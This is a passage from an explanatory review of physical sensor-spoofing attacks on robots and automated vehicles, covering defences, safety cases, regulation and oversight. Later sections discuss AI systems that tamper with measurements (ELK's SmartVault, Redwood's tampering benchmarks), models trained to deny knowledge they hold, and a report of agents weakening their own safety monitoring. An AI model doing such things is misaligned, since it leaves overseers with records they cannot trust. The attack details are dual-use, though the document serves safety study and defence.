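The benefit was much more uneven. The table shows success rates before and after retraining for two models under three of the attacks.

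| Medium-strength attack | OpenVLA, varied objects | OpenVLA, long tasks | OpenVLA-OFT, varied objects | OpenVLA-OFT, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur from ultrasound | 0% → 66.6% | 0% → 8.0% | 51.0% → 99.0% | 36.2% → 92.2% |
| Truncated image | 0.6% → 3.4% | 0% → 0% | 74.0% → 96.6% | 45.0% → 79.8% |
| Projected image | 70.0% → 74.4% | 14.0% → 11.8% | 97.0% → 97.6% | 89.4% → 91.6% |

Retraining nearly removed the effect of blur on OpenVLA-OFT but helped OpenVLA much less when the image was truncated. OpenVLA's success rate under truncation rose from 4.6 to 35.6 per cent on tasks that varied object positions and from 11.6 to 23.4 per cent on tasks that varied the goal, but it stayed below 4 per cent on the two task sets shown in the table. The difference may be partly because a model can learn to interpret a blurred block but can't recover one that is missing from its only view, and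 OpenVLA-OFT uses more than one camera.

Lu and colleagues report these gains only in simulation, where the undefended models had also done much better than on the real arm. An attack with a different distortion would test whether the models had become robust in general or had only learned to handle six particular effects. Retraining on camera attacks also leaves the microphone unprotected.

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) studied the effect of aiming a coloured spotlight at a robot's workspace. This changes the scene and is not signal injection, because the camera records the coloured light accurately, but the usual defence against both is training on altered images. In simulation, the worst spotlight reduced the success rates of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, from between 58 and 89 per cent to zero. After training on images with randomly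 altered colour, brightness and sharpness, the model performed almost as well under the spotlight as without it.

The retrained model had achieved this by ignoring colour. When Watanabe and colleagues gave it black-and-white images, its success rates stayed within three percentage points of those on colour images, while the original model's fell to 10 per cent or below. The standard tasks had not revealed this because they rarely require a robot to distinguish objects of the same shape by colour.

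Watanabe and colleagues then asked a physical robot arm to pick up either a red or a blue ball. In normal light, the original model succeeded in 78.8 per cent of 80 trials and the retrained one in 48.8 per cent. Nine in ten of the retrained model's failures involved the wrong ball. After such training, a robot that sorted medicines by label colour could pass the standard tests and still be dangerous in use.

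Watanabe and colleagues corrected the problem by varying brightness and the other properties but leaving hue unchanged. SmolVLA then succeeded in 95 per cent of colour tasks in normal light and 88.8 per cent under the spotlight. The same correction did little for a larger model, π0.5, whose success rate on colour tasks in normal light was 47.5 per cent before any retraining and 51.3 per cent after it. π0.5 already confused the colours before it was retrained, and the researchers suspect this was because of its earlier training. They tested only fixed lights, not a light that changed over time or an attacker who adapted to the new training.

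Lu and colleagues measured clean-task performance on the same family of simulated tasks that did not reveal the loss of colour. The drop of about 3 per cent may therefore be accurate for those tasks but not reflect the loss of some ability they do not require. Testers need tasks that depend on whatever the model learned to ignore in training to find such a loss.

Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee for a learned model. Wang, Xu and Li describe one called CertVLA, which runs the model repeatedly with different parts of the image hidden and checks whether the resulting actions agree, though the repeated runs make it slow. Such a guarantee applies only to the changes it was designed to cover, and a laser that washes out the whole image leaves no clean part to rely on.

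### Safety controllers and fallbacks

A safety controller provides the last chance to stop a false reading from causing a dangerous movement. Just before the machine moves, it checks the proposed action and changes it if it would break a rule, such as keeping a minimum distance from the car ahead. It can do this without identifying the cause of the planner's bad choice. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider defences in the control software broadly useful, but mostly against large or persistent errors.

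A controller that relies on the same false information as the planner will apply its rules to the wrong surroundings. In tests by Sahu and colleagues, a safety controller did not keep Interfuser on course under continuous blur. Even without an attack, the controller made the car drive too cautiously to finish the route in time.

*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) links secure estimation theory to control through a safety filter, which adjusts the planned command so that the system stays within a set of safe states. The paper proves that the filter keeps the system safe if up to s sensors give false readings and the state can still be recovered after removing any 2s sensors. If the state can be recovered after removing any s sensors, but not any 2s, the guarantee holds as long as some allowed command satisfies all the filter's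 constraints. It is generally difficult to establish in advance that such a command will always exist.

The greenhouse shows how that can fail. If two thermometers read 20 degrees and two read 35, switching off the heater is a sensible response to either temperature. But if two read 2 degrees and two read 38, the plants may freeze with the heater off or overheat with it on. The system can detect that something is wrong, but it has no command that is safe in both cases.

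A car may face the same difficulty. Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could hand control to a backup that parks the car or performs another prepared manoeuvre, but they leave this to future work. Braking is usually safer when an obstacle may not be real, but not with a lorry close behind. A backup that steers to the roadside needs at least one sensor it can trust to find it. An adaptive attacker who wants to stop the car may also trigger the alarm deliberately, because the fallback would stop the car as effectively as a false signal that the alarm missed.

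## What the evidence means for safety-critical control

A fallback that stops a car is one part of the safety case engineers make for the car. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market, and contrasts it with a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach.

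### Claims, evidence and assumptions

The maker of a driverless shuttle that carries visitors around a hospital campus at up to 30 km/h might claim that the shuttle will stop for anyone who steps into its path. This claim depends on three smaller ones: that the perception software detects the person in time, that the planner decides to brake, and that the brakes stop the shuttle in the distance left. Measured stopping distances are evidence for the claim about the brakes, and the evidence for the claim about perception might be the software's results on 100,000 recorded pedestrians.

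Assumptions are the conditions under which the evidence supports the claim. For example, the stopping distances hold only if the tyres have enough tread. Every safety case needs assumptions, and this one is easy to defend because a mechanic can measure the tread.

The tests with recorded pedestrians rely on the faithful-input assumption. Nobody was attacking the sensors that made those recordings, so the results support the claim only when the shuttle's readings are as accurate as the recorded ones. A simulator has the same limitation because it calculates the camera image from the simulated scene. Track and road tests have it too, unless the testers falsify a reading. Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, describe controllers as having to "blindly believe" their sensors. An engineer may never write the assumption down, because it seems to follow from what a sensor is.

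The maker can replace it with a narrower claim that testers can check. For example, the maker could claim that if the front camera's image becomes false while the shuttle is travelling at 30 km/h, the shuttle will still stop for a person its LiDAR detects. Testers could falsify the image on a closed track, with a dummy in the road, and add the results to the evidence. The safety case would still assume that the LiDAR is accurate at that moment, but an assessor could now find and question that assumption.

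### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose the maker wants dangerous perception errors to occur less than once in 100 million hours. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electrical and electronic faults, sets the same figure for random hardware failures in its most demanding class. Testing could hardly prove directly that a system meets this target. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour, so the maker would need about 300 million failure-free hours of testing.

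Redundancy appears to offer a much cheaper route. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each have their own detection software, and each of these channels is wrong with probability p = 1/10,000 in a given hour. Showing that takes about 30,000 failure-free hours per channel. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both are wrong in the same hour is

p² = (1/10,000)² = 1/100,000,000

which is the target.

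Real channels share some causes of failure, such as fog, a power supply or gaps in the training data. Let β be the share of each channel's failures that come from a cause affecting both. The chance that both are wrong is then

P = β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

If β is 1 per cent, the first term is 1 in a million and the second is just under 1 in 100 million. The total is about 1 in a million, a hundred times the figure for independent channels, and almost all of it comes from shared causes. A third channel would hardly help if the same causes also affected it. Making each channel ten times more reliable would reduce P only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the channels were independent.

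A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would accumulate about 11 million hours a year. At the rate calculated for independent failures, the fleet would have one double failure every nine years, compared with about 11 a year if β is 1 per cent.

β is also very hard to measure. In a million hours, a channel would fail about 100 times, and only one of those failures would have a shared cause. A test of 30,000 hours can't distinguish a β of 1 per cent from one of zero, so the number with the largest effect on the result usually comes from an engineer's judgement.

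Neither figure is an upper limit on the risk from an attacker, who can choose the moment and try to make both channels wrong at once. If *a* is the chance of an attack in any hour and *s* is the chance that it succeeds against both channels, attacks add roughly *a·s* to *P*. With one attack every 100,000 hours and a 50% chance of success, they would add 5 in a million, five times the common-cause figure. These values are illustrative, since nobody has published a defensible estimate of *a* for driverless cars.

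Redundancy can still help by lowering s, particularly if the channels have different weaknesses. But a·s does not depend on p, so a long record of reliable driving provides almost no information about a·s. Attacks can also be concentrated in one place, unlike random failures, which are scattered across a fleet. A device beside a busy junction might affect every passing car of the same model until someone removed it.

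### How the rules divide the problem

Suppose a laser hides a pedestrian from a car's LiDAR and the car doesn't brake. The current edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, deals with hazards from malfunctions. No component has malfunctioned here, so the standard does not directly address the cause.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the conditions, such as when a camera misses a pedestrian in low sunlight. It leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards.

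The main such standard for cars is ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021. It gives manufacturers a method for analysing threats but no list of attacks that a car must withstand, so it covers false physical signals only if the manufacturer's analysis includes them. One of its methods for rating an attack's feasibility considers the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment the attacker would need.

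European law makes a similar division. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, separates functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, from operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise without a system fault. Operational hazards include false or missed detections, fog and sunlight. They also include foreseeable misuse by other road users, which a lawyer might argue covers someone with a laser, though the definition doesn't mention attacks. The sun and a laser could wash out a camera image in the same way, but engineers would analyse the sun as a performance limit and the laser as a security threat. A hazard that could belong to either analysis can therefore be left out of both.

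*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts international work on vehicle rules, is more explicit. Manufacturers need approval under it for the cybersecurity of new vehicle types in countries that apply it. Its annex lists threats that every risk assessment must consider and pairs them with mitigations. Several entries concern sensors or the data they produce.

| Threat in the annex | Paired mitigation | Likely value against a false physical signal |
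|---|---|---|
| Spoofed messages, including satellite navigation messages | Check that messages are authentic and unaltered | Useful only if the signal carries something to authenticate |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Little against light or sound that reaches the sensor directly |
| Manipulation of what a sensor collects, such as using a magnet on a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | Useful if the attacker has to reach the vehicle itself |
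| Interference with monitoring systems, such as those that record journeys | Access controls, and possibly comparison of data from different sources | Comparison may expose a false reading |

The list recognises physical interference, but most of its remedies are better suited to computer networks. It only suggests comparing sources, which would help most, and does so under a different threat. However, the regulation requires manufacturers to find another appropriate mitigation when the listed one is insufficient, so a manufacturer that identifies a serious risk from lasers must address it even if the listed remedies don't.

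The approval authority tests a sample of the manufacturer's security measures, focusing on risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rates as high. If the manufacturer decides that an attack is too difficult to matter, the authority may never test the defences against it.

### The rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a regulation and a parallel global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the first as number 185. According to the summary on its page *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, and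 monitor vehicles after release. The summary doesn't mention attacks on sensors.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach helps with signal injection because any fixed test would soon be out of date. But it gives assessors a lot of responsibility. An assessor who never asks what happens when a sensor reading is false could approve an otherwise thorough safety case that doesn't address it.

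The rules also need a way to decide which risks are unreasonable. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) lists a proposal from SAE, an engineering standards body, to treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that. Such an analysis works well for a camera that fails in heavy rain, because engineers can find out how often heavy rain falls, but less well for attacks, whose frequency could rise sharply after someone publishes an easier method.

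*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". Where appropriate, providers must also address inputs designed to make a model err. The wording does not mention sensors or physical signals. Signal injection fits the general duty to resist third-party attacks better than the specific duty on inputs, because a model that brakes for a false obstacle may be responding correctly to its input.

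Article 15 of the Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because they are in Section B of Annex I. Lawmakers must instead take its requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that a 2026 amendment moved machinery, including many industrial robots, to the same section. The effect of Article 15 on much of the equipment in which a false reading could injure someone will therefore depend on other laws.

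The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant solely for automation or convenience. This test depends on the provider's intent, but a false reading could make a robot dangerous whatever its software was intended to do.

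The high-risk rules also will not apply until December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By that month, only one of the standards that will help companies comply had appeared, and it covers quality management. The rest were still in development, including any that will set out what Article 15 means in practice.

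### When stopping is safe

If a vehicle can't trust its sensors, the usual response is to stop. The EU regulation calls this a minimal risk manoeuvre. It brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A stationary car can't run into a hidden pedestrian, so stopping limits harm even when nobody knows which reading is false.

This protection can do a lot of harm if false alarms are frequent. Suppose a check runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million runs. It runs 36,000 times an hour, so a car would stop needlessly about every 28 hours. The fleet of 3,000 cars would make more than 1,000 needless stops a day. If real attacks occurred once in 100,000 hours and the check caught them all, there would still be 3,600 false alarms for every real one. Stopping at every alarm would reduce total harm only if stopping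 in a real attack prevented, on average, more than 3,600 times the harm that a needless stop causes.

Engineers can require an alarm to last for several frames, which removes many brief errors but delays the response to a real attack. A car could also slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the alarm continues, since slowing is usually less disruptive than stopping and leaves more time to check.

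Where a car stops also matters, because a stable, stationary car is still unsafe on a railway crossing or just beyond a blind bend. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out in April 2026, two months before the UN forum adopted its rules, that the text did not require a report when a vehicle stopped successfully in an unsafe location. Without such reports, regulators might count a dangerous stop as a success.

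Under the European Commission's regulation, an on-board operator may ask a stopped vehicle to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, and a remote operator may do the same if it is safe. Neither operator may drive the vehicle, so the automated system still does the driving, possibly with the sensors whose readings caused the stop.

Other machines have no comparable safe state. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop, so it needs another source of position or attitude data. A surgical robot can freeze, which may be better than moving in response to a false image, but its instruments might be inside a patient who is bleeding. The surgical team then needs a quick way to remove the instruments and finish the operation by hand.

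Barua and Al Faruque list several attacks on equipment of this kind. In one, researchers used infrared light to make a drug infusion pump deliver an overdose. Stopping the pump would prevent the overdose but could harm a patient who depends on a continuous supply. Another attack used sound on the pressure sensor of a hospital room kept at low pressure to contain contaminated air. Switching off the ventilation there could release the air. In a third, a magnetic field falsified a sensor's reading in a solar inverter, and the resulting harm was the shutdown of a weak local power grid.

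Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can stop safely after a failure, and fail-operational if it has to keep working. A fail-operational system needs enough trustworthy sensors to keep working, so its safety case must address whether one cause, or one attacker, could affect them all.

### Tolerable risk or untested assumption

Many engineers consider the risk tolerable for ordinary vehicles because the attacker usually has to be near the target, the more capable equipment is expensive, and the vehicle has other sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues support part of this view, since they consider it still difficult to create a false object within five metres of a car that has a modern LiDAR and a robust detector. An attacker at the roadside also has simpler options, such as throwing a brick.

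The law partly supports this reasoning. The EU regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Suppose human drivers have two serious crashes per million hours and an automated system, with no attackers, has one. Attacks could then add up to one serious crash per million hours without raising the overall risk above the human level. A society might sensibly accept that, just as it accepts that people can dazzle human drivers with lasers.

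Security researchers object that the total depends on assumptions nobody has tested. Barua and Al Faruque find that most defences are designed against a particular attack, with no general standard for judging them. Researchers have also tested few attacks against systems with sensor fusion, so there is little evidence about redundancy. The review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues identifies 12 attack routes that earlier work had overlooked, and proof-of-concept experiments support several of them. The review excludes end-to-end driving models, so it provides no direct evidence that they are safe.

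An automated car can also compare badly with a human driver. The draft UN rules used a competent and careful human driver as their benchmark, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A laser in the eyes would impair that driver too. But false pulses that hide a pedestrian from a LiDAR would not hide them from a human, so a car that relied on the LiDAR could fail to brake when the benchmark driver would.

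The researchers' demand needs a limit, because no manufacturer can test every possible attack and every safety case rests on some untested assumptions. The standard of proof should depend on how much harm would follow if an assumption were false. For a slow robot behind a factory fence that can stop safely at any time, distance and access control are good reasons to accept the risk. A robotaxi at 60 km/h needs stronger evidence, such as a closed-track test of whether its other sensors would let it avoid a pedestrian whom a laser has hidden from the LiDAR. Aircraft and life-supporting medical devices need the strongest evidence because they may have no safe way to stop.

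Arguments that an attack is impractical because of distance or cost also need regular review, since the record range of LiDAR attacks rose sevenfold between 2023 and 2025. UNECE's Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current and to confirm at least once a year that their mitigations still work.

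## Oversight that assumes its inputs are true

A company stores vaccines in a cold room that must stay between 2 and 8 degrees. An AI system runs the cooling overnight, and each morning a supervisor in another city reads the temperature log and approves the night's work. If the log shows 5 degrees throughout, the supervisor will approve it, even if the room got too warm while the thermometer kept reading 5. The supervisor, whose job is to catch the system's mistakes, is also making the faithful-input assumption.

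The argument against relying on such an approval has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An overseer judges an AI system from a record of what happened.
2. The record comes from sensors or other channels whose readings do not prove what caused them.
3. Someone can alter the record more cheaply than the outcome.
4. An approving verdict therefore does not establish that the outcome was good.

The conclusion concerns proof, and a verdict can fall short of proof and still be informative. Suppose the room stays cold on nine nights in ten, the log always looks good on those nights, and f is the chance that it also looks good on a bad night. Then

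P(cold | good log) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1·f)

If only rare faults produce a misleading log and f, the share of bad nights that produce a good log, is 1 per cent, a good log raises the supervisor's confidence from 90 to 99.9 per cent. If someone falsifies the log on half of the bad nights, confidence rises only to about 95 per cent. If they falsify it on every bad night, confidence stays at 90 per cent and reading the log adds nothing. The value of oversight therefore depends on f, which the supervisor cannot learn from the log.

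### How well the premises hold

The supervisor has other ways to check the system besides reading the log. A colleague could visit the cold room with another thermometer on randomly chosen nights, and engineers could review the system's plans before it acts or study the model's internal workings. But routine oversight relies mostly on records, because one person may be responsible for hundreds of machines and can't visit them all.

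A single sensor's reading can't authenticate its cause, but a record can combine several sensors. In suitable systems, software can recover the true values as long as fewer than half of the sensors give false readings. The premise is therefore weaker for a well-designed record than for one thermometer. How much weaker depends on whether one party can reach most of the sensors, as a system that controls the whole building might.

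The claim about cost varies most from case to case. Let o be the cost of achieving the outcome, r the cost of altering the record, p the chance of discovery and L the loss that follows discovery. A party that wants only approval gains by falsifying the record when

r + p·L < o

Suppose proper cooling costs 100 euros a night, chilling only the thermometer costs 5, and being caught costs 1,000. With a 1 per cent chance of being caught, falsification costs 15 euros on average. With a 10 per cent chance, it costs 105, which is more than proper cooling, although altering the record is still cheaper than cooling the room. Some outcomes are also hard to fake for long. For example, a customer whose parcel never arrived will complain. But the loss from being caught deters an AI system only if its training or design makes it avoid that loss.

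### What a signed image proves

A digital signature can show that a camera's file has not been changed since it was signed, but not that the camera recorded the scene accurately. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a technical standard for signing media files. Each file carries a record of its history and a cryptographic link between that record and the file, so later changes to the file are detectable (C2PA, 2025). A trusted time stamp can also show that the file existed at a certain moment. C2PA states that these credentials show that the information is well formed and untampered with, and that the signer is on a list of trusted parties, but do not indicate whether the recorded history is "true".

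An overseer who receives a validly signed file can therefore largely rule out later editing. But as with a signed thermometer reading, the signature is valid even if the sensor's output was false.

An attacker can make a camera record a false scene without interfering with its sensor. If someone points a signing camera at a television displaying an edited photograph, the camera accurately records the light from the screen and signs the result. Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025), in *Scoop*, tested whether 43 adults could distinguish eight original photographs from eight taken of a television screen. The participants knew that some were copies, but they classified only 50.15 per cent of the pictures correctly, about what they would achieve by guessing.

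*Scoop* is also the name of the detection method that Liu, Farrukh and colleagues built. A phone's depth sensor uses light to measure the distance to each part of the scene, and a trained model estimates how deep the scene looks in the picture. The two disagree when the phone photographs a street shown on a television, because the street looks deep but the screen is flat. The team tested the method on 78 recaptured scenes and 44 ordinary ones. It was about 95 per cent accurate on an iPhone 14 Pro and 74 per cent on a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, with false-positive rates of 0.02 and 17.78 per cent.

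The method works only within about eight metres. It would miss a fake built as a three-dimensional model, or an altered contract on a flat page, because the measured and apparent depths agree in both cases. It also relies on a second sensor whose readings nobody can authenticate either, so it makes deception harder but still possible.

Even proof of origin can fail. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, Adam Horshack, a user of an online photography forum, showed in September 2025 that a function of the Nikon Z6 III could bypass the camera's authenticity check, and Nikon suspended its authentication service. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued since the service launched.

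Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* evaluates signed provenance, invisible watermarks and related methods. Its researchers modelled 60 combinations of these methods under realistic attacks, and 20 achieved what the report calls high-confidence authentication, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. The confidence is about where a file came from, and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz stressed in an interview that the labels are not meant to judge what is true.

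### Three ways to mislead an overseer

The oversight argument applies whether an outsider deceives only the AI, an outsider deceives both the AI and its overseer, or the party being overseen makes the measurements misleading. Each case needs a different remedy.

When an outsider deceives only the AI, an overseer with a separate source of information can catch the error. Any record taken from the software after the false signal enters contains the same error, so the overseer needs to measure the physical result independently, for example with a camera on the wall.

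Most of the 61 defences in the survey of robot security by Liu, Guo and colleagues focus on checking actions and monitoring the robot while it runs, but an action that suits a false observation may look reasonable. The researchers consider the integrity of the robot's internal picture underexplored and expect it to become a central concern.

If an AI and its overseer receive the same sensor data, one false signal can mislead both. For example, a driverless car that is unsure whether the road is clear might stop and ask a remote assistant, who sees only what the car's sensors send. Like any redundant channel, the assistant protects only against errors that the two do not share, so if a false signal has removed a pedestrian from all the data they receive, both will miss the pedestrian.

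A human assistant can still help when the deception is less complete. They may recognise from a washed-out image that the camera has been blinded, and refuse to approve the manoeuvre. If the attacker has hidden the pedestrian only from the LiDAR, the camera image might still show them, but the assistant has to receive that image and not just a diagram of the objects the software has detected. The hardest case is a plausible false reading in the one channel that both the assistant and the software depend on.

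Aviation has the same problem. Aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions, so a false position can reach the cockpit and an air traffic controller's display together. Radar can check that position because it doesn't rely on the aircraft's satellite receiver. Controllers used radar to guide pilots when interference made GPS unreliable near Dallas in 2022.

In the remaining case, the party under oversight produces the misleading record. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, worry most about this case. The party could be a company that runs an AI system, a government under inspection or the AI system itself. In the cold room, the AI might direct cold air at the thermometer because that uses less energy than cooling the vaccines.

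The sensor studies examine attacks by outsiders, so they apply only by analogy to an AI system that falsifies measurements itself. They show that a false reading can be plausible, that software can respond to it coherently, and that a log of the episode may look normal. They provide no evidence that an AI system would choose to do this, or that it could do so without being trained or instructed to.

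The analogy may also understate what such a system could do. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen assume an attacker who has no direct physical access to the target and can't change the quantity it measures. An AI that runs a building may have that access and be able to change that quantity. It might also not need physical signals, because it could alter files or software. ABC News reported in October 2026 that some of OpenAI's agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. Weakening a monitor is different from giving it false measurements, but both can leave the overseer with a record that omits important information.

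### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains the best-known analysis of this case. In its thought experiment, an AI controls the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and many sensors and machines for stopping thieves. The owner watches the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery.

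The AI uses a trained model to predict what camera footage would follow from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether samples of the predicted footage look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then picks the actions whose predicted footage the second model scores highest.

Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it but leave a fake in its place, or make the camera show a diamond that has gone. If the footage looks the same, nothing in the search favours the sequences that keep the diamond safe. This requires no intention to deceive, because the search optimises what people will see.

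Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, but give two reasons for not relying on them. First, a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools every sensor, and ARC wants methods that work even in the worst case. Second, they consider it unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from a system that is searching for ways around them.

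"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes using what the predictor has already worked out. To forecast that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has tampered with it, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, and this is the latent knowledge. A second component, the reporter, would read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

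The reporter is hard to train because people can provide correct answers only for situations they understand. They would train it on simple cases and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. A direct translator converts the predictor's model of events into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage.

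| Situation | What happened | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple case, no theft | Diamond is safe | Diamond is safe | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Simple case, obvious theft | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone | "No" | "No" |
| Complicated case, hidden tampering | Diamond is gone | Diamond is safe | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contains only the first two situations, in which the reporters give identical answers, so training can't distinguish them by their errors. If the people who label the data sometimes make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

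The thought experiment shows that a dishonest reporter is possible, but gives no estimate of how likely one is. In ARC's method, one side proposes a training strategy and the other looks for any conceivable situation in which it fails. Someone who only needs a method that usually works could reasonably set a lower standard. To keep the analysis manageable, Christiano and colleagues assume the predictor reasons with a network of linked probabilities. They accept that real models are messier, but think this would, if anything, make honest reporting harder.

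This approach also can't help much when an outsider has deceived the AI, because it can only elicit knowledge the AI has. If a roadside laser hides a pedestrian from a car and no other sensor detects them, the car's model may contain no trace of the pedestrian for a reporter to reveal. An AI that planned the tampering or predicted its effects would have knowledge to elicit.

The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, looks for another way to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from those in which someone tampers with the cameras. The idea is that the two may look alike but arise for different reasons inside the model.

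### Measurement tampering as an experiment

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, turned the thought experiment into a measurable test using four text datasets. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome hidden from the detection method. When every measurement is favourable, the example is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if it is bad.

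The examples come in two groups. In the trusted group, which represents situations people understand well, the measurements always match the outcome. In the untrusted group they sometimes don't, and the mismatches aren't labelled. The detection method has to separate the real positives from the fake ones.

The main score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

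| Dataset | Good outcome | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program still has a "diamond" in its "vault" after it runs | Shine, hardness and a printed list of contents | Four techniques beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really meets its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | Three techniques beat the baselines |
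| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Three features of an edited version of the text | Two techniques beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description requires | Results of 5 to 10 test cases | No technique beat the baselines |

In the diamond dataset, one part of the program protects the diamond and another tries to steal it. A fake positive might replace the diamond with a hard rock and rewrite the function that reports shine. Each of the eight versions of the dataset had 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples, and a tenth of the untrusted ones were fake positives.

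The most promising technique relies on tampering that only partly succeeds. If an AI interferes with two cameras but succeeds with only one, the cameras disagree. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal numbers, to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones with conflicting measurements. They hoped that successful and failed tampering would look similar inside the model. On the diamond dataset, this probe scored 0.93.

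A second probe, which learned to distinguish trusted positives from all untrusted positives, scored 0.91. The idea was that the fake positives would look stranger than the real ones. When Roger and colleagues set a threshold intended to let 5 per cent of the fakes through, the two probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 per cent.

These scores are hard to judge because the paper contradicts itself. In its discussion of the diamond results, no technique comes close to a probe trained on the true outcomes, but in its summary table, four techniques nearly match that probe. Another test raises doubts about what the detectors learned. When Roger and colleagues replaced the programming language's keywords and symbols with random letters, the results hardly changed, which they took as a hint that the models mostly used patterns unrelated to what they had learned about code. Programs generated from templates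 could contain patterns that real tampering would not.

The failure on function correctness matters more in practice because this dataset is closest to the ordinary problem of a program that passes its tests but is wrong. The models also struggled to predict the test results. Conflicting measurements are weak evidence of tampering in this dataset, since a program that fails some tests is usually just faulty.

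Roger and colleagues tested these detectors on fixed examples that they had written tampering into, so no AI was trying to defeat the detectors. They left it to later work to test systems trained to avoid detection, which research on sensor defences would call adaptive attackers.

They also note that their approach can't tell whether signs of attempted tampering come from the AI itself or from an outsider whose interference the AI blocked. It might therefore penalise an AI for protecting the measurements.

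How useful such detectors could become depends partly on which outcomes people can measure. Roger and colleagues argue that concrete, short-term measurements would be enough to oversee many tasks. In their example, an AI that runs a power plant might tamper with the meters or buy electricity instead of generating it, and good measurements would expose either. A reviewer on the LessWrong page *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* replies that nobody can construct robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. Roger and colleagues partly agree, because people may be unable to judge AI alignment research until it has produced a full solution. The reviewer's objection is strong for work like that but much weaker for a power plant or a cold room, where several instruments can measure the result within hours.

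In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word never appeared in the model's training data or instructions. The researchers recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal workings.

Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues tried harder cases in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for example, answered as if it knew the user was female but denied knowing this when asked. Another language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. Many methods beat simple baselines, and the best ones wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue.

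These results show that researchers can sometimes uncover what a model knows even when it denies knowing it. They are a modest step towards the SmartVault, though, because the researchers had planted the secrets and could check every answer, and the experiments involved no sensor readings. The human simulator is a problem exactly when people can't check the answer, and experiments with planted secrets can't fully reproduce that situation.

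### Nuclear safeguards

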